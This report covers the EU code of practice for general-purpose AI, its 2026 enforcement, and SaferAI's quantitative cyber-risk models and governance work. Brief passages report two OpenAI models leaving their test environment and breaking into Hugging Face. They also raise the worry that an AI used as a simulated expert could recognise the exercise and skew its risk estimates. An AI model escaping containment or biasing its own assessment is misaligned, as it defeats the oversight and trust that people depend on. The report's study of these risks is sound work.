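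The Code's risk analysis has five parts: tests of the model, risk modelling, risk estimation, monitoring after release, and general information such as forecasts. Campos and Papadatos saw the modelling and estimation as major advances on what companies were doing. Campos said that only Meta had published its risk scenarios, and that it was hard for outsiders to criticise the other companies' thresholds without knowing what they were meant to prevent.

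An estimate gives the probability and severity of the harm, and it can be a range. Campos's example was a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. He believed that some companies already made such estimates but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. Under the Code, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should see the estimates, but Campos doubted that the public would.

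The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, and it may not release a model whose risk is unacceptable. Campos thought this would rule out a provision in Anthropic's policy that allowed temporary safeguards when the permanent ones were not ready. But the company still chooses the acceptable level itself, as it does under prEN 18228. Papadatos listed this as one of the Code's gaps, although he accepted that regulators would find it hard to set thresholds for every risk while the field is young.

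If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. The Code sets goals and largely lets companies choose how to meet them. Campos read its security goal as requiring companies to protect the model against theft by anyone other than a state, including their own employees. This is roughly the "security level 3" of SaferAI's worked example, and Campos doubted that companies would reach it by mid-2026.

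The company sends its model report to the AI Office. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, describes how the model is supposed to behave, and includes a small random sample of inputs and outputs from the tests. Someone at the talk asked how the office would know the sample was random. Campos conceded that the office could not watch companies choose the sample, and said he relied on large companies breaking the law less often than people expect.

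The allocation of responsibility surprised Campos most, because few companies had anything like it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Campos explained that an executive answers for each risk, a committee deals only with risk, someone runs the process, and internal auditors check it from outside the process.

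Finally, companies must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity, and investigate the causes. Campos compared this with aviation, where reports of accidents and near misses showed that people caused more failures than machines, and the industry changed its priorities. He also wanted companies to be required to respond to reports. AI companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 had set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities, but when someone tested the addresses, almost none of the companies fixed the problem.

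Much of the Code had some precedent. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Siméon Campos and others, compared the Code's third draft with the published documents of more than a dozen companies. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety measures. It did not assess whether any company complied, and a relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure demands. The result fits Campos's complaint that each company picked a different set of practices and none was best at everything. It also weakens the argument that the Code demands the impossible, at least for measures that several companies had already written into their policies.

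### The "state of the art"

Several measures in the Code require companies to follow the state of the art. Campos thought this gave researchers a new way to influence companies. Previously they had to persuade a company to adopt their work, and few companies would if it required any sacrifice. Now a researcher could develop a better method and show it to the AI Office, which might ask companies to use it within eight to twelve months. He said risk modelling and risk estimation had the most room for improvement, and that SaferAI worked on both, so SaferAI stands to gain if he is right.

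The same phrase has almost the opposite effect in prEN 18228. There it means generally accepted good practice, which, according to a note, does not necessarily include the latest research. A new method would have to become common before the standard required it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has complained that standards change too slowly for general-purpose AI. That complaint applies to this definition and helps explain why Campos was so enthusiastic about the Code.

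His route depends on the AI Office having the staff and the will to update its expectations. The closest thing to an example so far is the Commission's October 2026 report on responsibilities, which draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the Code's wording into a checklist for companies. But the report interprets an existing measure and does not add a new research method.

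### Objections from both sides

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission responds that the Code is voluntary and that signing it increases legal certainty. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's obligations and find another way to show that it meets them. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, because it signed only the safety and security chapter.

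Papadatos mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives of other businesses asked for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules, but the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

Campos's main regret was that the Code was too weak on whistleblowers. Protection for them was in the first three drafts but not the last. He called this one of the Code's biggest failures and guessed that a large company had pushed for the cut, though he said he was not sure. A separate EU law on whistleblowers provides some of this protection. By August 2026 the Commission had also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the new powers. The channel does not by itself protect people who use it from losing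 their jobs.

Papadatos also worried that the Code did not cover models that a company uses only internally, which he saw as a major source of loss-of-control risk. He thought a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, might be bearable for companies already spending far more than they earned. Campos expected the worst performers to do as little as they could get away with, and thought the EU alone would struggle to stop them. He was more hopeful that the Code would improve the best companies by making them develop methods that others could copy.

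### Enforcement in 2026

Campos's "rough guess" in August 2025 was that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026. He said that enforcement for new models had, in principle, already begun, but only the duties had taken effect. The Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines started on 2 August 2026. The guess was wrong as a prediction of what regulators would compel, because no company faced a penalty for ignoring the Code in mid-2026.

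It is harder to judge whether companies met 75% of the commitments voluntarily, because the full model reports go only to the AI Office. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its practices matched the Code, but that was the company's own account. Other evidence is less encouraging. Several large developers had weakened their promises to pause by then. The Commission did not publish its report on responsibilities, the area where Campos expected the biggest change, until October, and it said the measure on allocating them still needed clarification.

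Incident reporting had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If so, the reporting system did not give regulators the early warning that Campos and Papadatos had hoped for.

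The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. That month, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

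The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. Campos had expected Meta, which did not sign the Code of Practice, to be facing a fine by about this time, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Their cases may also show whether the gap Papadatos saw around internal models is real. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers the testing of such models. If they are right, the Commission could be unable to fine anyone for a loss of control even when it has clear evidence of one.

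## Risk models, government contracts and the change of focus

The Code of Practice requires companies to model and estimate the risks of their most capable AI with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. SaferAI has been developing one since at least March 2025, when it published a small pilot study. In December 2025 it published a general method and a set of risk models for cyberattacks. The UK government and the European Commission have both hired SaferAI for related work.

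### The pilot of March 2025

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers one step of an imagined attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group tries to create and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success at this step without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts in this pilot study estimated how that chance would change if the group had full use of a language model.

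The researchers used Cybench to give the experts a sense of how capable the model was. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each of its 40 tasks. The researchers chose five tasks, the easiest of which had taken seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. For each one, they asked for the probability of success if this were the hardest task the model could reliably solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it with their group and revise it. Discussion sometimes changed the estimates a lot, and one expert's answer for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%.

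With models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the criminals' estimated chance of success was 30–35%. This was an uplift of 5–10 percentage points, which the paper writes as 5–10%. Uplift is the increase in the probability or size of a harm that comes from access to an AI model. The relative increase was between a fifth and two fifths. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise the chance of success to 40–65%. Much stronger models have since replaced those in the pilot, so its estimate for "current" AI is out of date.

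The organisers had split the experts into two groups, whose disagreement is still relevant. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that competition puzzles are self-contained while real malware work is messy, so success at puzzles is weak evidence of how much a model would help. On a task that had taken humans two hours, both remaining members of the sceptical group answered 30%, while the other group's answers ranged from 32% to 45%.

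By then only five people were contributing usable answers. The researchers had invited twenty, and nine attended. Two of those left after an hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. Murray and colleagues pointed out that small panels are common in such studies because leading experts are hard to recruit. They concluded that more puzzle benchmarks would not settle the disagreement, and called for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

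### The general method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) extended the approach from a single step to whole scenarios. The modellers first choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. For cyberattacks, existing lists gave 560 combinations, which the modellers narrowed down by favouring attacks that are realistic, have often happened before and would probably change with AI.

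They then split the scenario into parameters. The expected harm per year, R, is

R = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success. P is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete several steps and each has its own probability, given success in the one before. Small changes therefore compound. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the expected harm would slightly more than double. In the pilot's scenario, raising the malware step from 25% to 35% and changing nothing else would increase it by 40%.

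Deciding how finely to split a scenario takes judgement. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but a detailed model can miss routes that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question.

The third step is to use historical records and case studies to set a baseline without AI, which a specialist then reviews. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. This is a good sign, though it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of records to compare against.

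Next, the modellers link each parameter to a key risk indicator, in practice a benchmark. They want benchmarks that current models have not yet mastered, with fixed scoring and tasks that they can rank by difficulty. Experts then estimate each parameter at about five levels of difficulty, much as in the pilot. For each estimate, they give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

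Finally, a computer combines the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. It fits probability distributions to each expert's estimates, then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly harm. The many results form a range of possible harms, with a probability for each part of the range. Each draw uses only one expert's distributions because one person's answers tend to be related. For example, someone who expects AI to help with one step may expect it to help with the others too.

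### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model must find, exploit or patch. For each scenario, the paper compared three cases: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench in October 2025, and the best BountyBench score the paper used was 12.5%.

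Human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part. A scenario with ten parameters and five levels of difficulty can require 50 sets of estimates from each person in each of two rounds, and the work takes weeks or months. SaferAI therefore used five simulated experts to cover all nine scenarios. Each was an instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to answer as a different kind of security specialist. One human specialist checked their answers for implausible values.

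In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated a higher risk with the AI of the time than without it. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase, because the simulated experts thought AI could already help to research targets and personalise emails. The hypothetical AI raised the risks further. In some scenarios, the risk rose mainly because AI drew in more attackers, and in others because it made attacks more successful or more damaging. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

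The other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, showed less risk with AI than without it. The reason given in the simulated experts' answers was that the AI tools of the time would mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the decrease to a flaw in those answers, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This lowered the average wherever the baseline included a small chance of very large values. The same flaw lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it. The models may therefore also understate the uplift in scenarios that look normal.

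Risk estimates for the ransomware scenario varied widely, both between the human and simulated experts and among the humans. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The humans' average for total risk was above the range containing the middle half of the results because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

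Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. This is a problem for SaferAI's own framework, which requires a company to keep its risk below a stated limit. If an estimate can change tenfold depending on who gives it, it cannot show whether a company is below the limit. The models are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack defenders should work on first. SaferAI also argues that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when they all describe a risk with a word like "significant".

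### Weaknesses and replies

The link between a test score and real harm is still the weakest part. For example, neither benchmark tests social engineering, so for some steps the experts had to extrapolate from quite different skills. Murray and colleagues accept this criticism but reply that better evidence is hard to get. Uplift studies are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one with state spies, and they only measure models that already exist. A benchmark lets experts estimate the effects of future models too. But once models solve nearly all of its tasks, the scores no longer distinguish one model from the next, and SaferAI has to find a harder test and ask the experts again.

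Simulated experts make that repetition practical. SaferAI expects them to improve as language models do, and says they only need to match human forecasters to be useful. But five simulated experts based on one model may share the same blind spots. In SaferAI's earlier tests, their reasoning closely matched that of only one of two groups of human experts, and their estimates resembled those of the more cautious humans. They therefore do little to settle the disagreement about what puzzle scores mean.

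The cyber models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that people can still get round the safeguards of leading models, and the second by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions suit a study of what attackers could do with AI. But SaferAI's framework pairs risk indicators with control indicators, and these models cover only the risk indicators. Companies cannot yet use them to estimate how much risk a safeguard removes, although the report criticises existing company policies for the same gap. The report suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

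SaferAI has proposed ways to check its estimates. It wants to publish predictions before uplift studies begin and compare them with the results. One of its models also predicts that each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to see. This would test the model, although AI and cybercrime are both changing so quickly that it would be hard to prove AI caused the increase.

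### What an expert workshop left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray and Papadatos co-wrote, reported on a workshop of 22 experts. Researchers have not agreed on the basic structure of a risk model or how to handle links between parameters. The number of pairs that might be linked rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Most current models treat parameters as independent, even though an AI that improves at one step of an attack usually improves at others.

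Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to set limits on risk. Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help compare safeguards, but it cannot show that an AI system is safe enough, because that requires knowing how high the risk might be. The baseline is also becoming harder to establish, because criminals increasingly use AI in ways investigators cannot see and records of attacks without AI are becoming scarce.

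The participants had mixed views on simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the AI that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the AI being assessed, and a more capable one might recognise the exercise and bias its answers. They recommend using several different risk models side by side, as weather forecasters do. If the models' damage estimates differ but they all show the same safeguard working best, that may be enough for some decisions. None of this fully validates the models, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened.

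In 2023, Campos accused companies of ignoring established risk management. SaferAI's staff now describe a harder problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which Papadatos and Gealy co-wrote, still lists conflicts with established practice. But it also lists problems on which scientists have not reached a consensus, and a company cannot solve these unsettled problems by copying the nuclear industry.

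### Work for governments

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired SaferAI on 2 October 2025 to review how the government's AI Security Institute assesses risk. The contract was worth £63,542.92, according to the award notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025). DSIT received one tender and awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons only SaferAI could do the work. DSIT does not explain those reasons in the notice.

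The European work will last longer and is closer to regulation. On 2 February 2026, FAR.AI announced a three-year project for the AI Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (FAR.AI, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). FAR.AI, a technical AI safety nonprofit, leads the consortium. SecureBio contributes expertise on biological threats, and SaferAI on governance and risk modelling. They will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They will also develop tests, try to break models' safeguards, and brief the Commission on new developments.

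The project takes SaferAI's method beyond cyberattacks, the only area in which Murray and colleagues had tested it in depth. They believe it will work in the new areas, but fewer people know both biology and AI than know both cybersecurity and AI. Cybersecurity specialists also have a shared catalogue of the steps in an attack, which SaferAI used to build its models, and nothing equivalent exists for these weapons. The lack of recent biological attacks helps a little, because it limits how high the baseline can be.

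### Funding, leadership and priorities

Before these contracts, Adam Gleave gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000, praising the team's reputation and contacts. His grant note mentions the first ratings, so he must have written it after they came out in October 2024. It probably dates from before April 2025, since Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all such grants from that month to June 2026 and none went to SaferAI. Gleave warned that rapid growth under inexperienced leaders would strain the organisation, and that working on standards, ratings and policy advice at the same time made this worse. He wrote that the team intended to explore "a more focused approach" over the following six months.

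SaferAI's funding plans suggest that it already wanted to do more risk modeling. According to Manifund, it planned to use the next $300,000 first to hire machine-learning researchers to develop risk models with Murray. It also wanted to start paying Campos, who had been living on other grants. Its leaders thought they could use more than €2 million in total. They said institutional and private funders from the AI safety field supported them, but they could not publish a full list.

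The six months ended by September 2025 at the latest, and SaferAI had not dropped any of its main activities by then. It published new ratings in July 2025 and updated them in July 2026, and its staff were still attending standards meetings in November 2025. Its work on risk modelling grew, with three papers in December 2025, between the British contract and the European one, and the workshop report in 2026. The dated evidence therefore supports a shift of emphasis towards risk models and government work, which SaferAI had planned by early 2025, with no sign that it gave up its other activities.

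The leadership changed during the same period. A profile of Siméon Campos on a Singapore government website, dated 26 April 2025, lists him as founder and chief executive, and he was still running SaferAI in August 2025. His undated OECD profile lists him as founder and board member, which leaves Papadatos as the senior executive. Papadatos was already managing director when Gleave made his grant, so his title does not help to date the handover. The handover must have happened after August 2025, but the exact date and the reasons are unclear.

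### Independence

SaferAI now rates AI companies, helps write their industry's standards, and advises a regulator that can fine them. It also stands to gain if the AI Office adopts its risk models as the state of the art. This gives it an interest in recommending more risk modelling, though it does not make its advice wrong.

SaferAI's work for companies is a more serious concern for its ratings than its work for the AI Office. Jackson and colleagues say that one organisation should not provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. SaferAI did something close to this when it helped G42 write its safety framework and then graded the result. SaferAI disclosed its role, and a rating based on public documents is less thorough than an audit, but the same principle applies to ratings too. The AI Office, as a regulator, has no obvious reason to want one company to score above another,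 but a company facing a fine could still object if the evidence came from an organisation that had already rated it poorly in public.

The field is also small enough that the same people appear in several roles. Gleave, who funded SaferAI, is the chief executive of FAR.AI, as Manifund's *Adam Gleave* records, and FAR.AI leads SaferAI's European project. When he made the grant, he declared that he had no significant relationship with the team, and nothing suggests that the grant influenced the later bid. Publishing more information would have fewer drawbacks than banning all such connections, which would leave regulators with few knowledgeable advisers. SaferAI already publishes the reasons for its scores, and it could add who graded G42 and, if its funders agree, who pays for the ratings.
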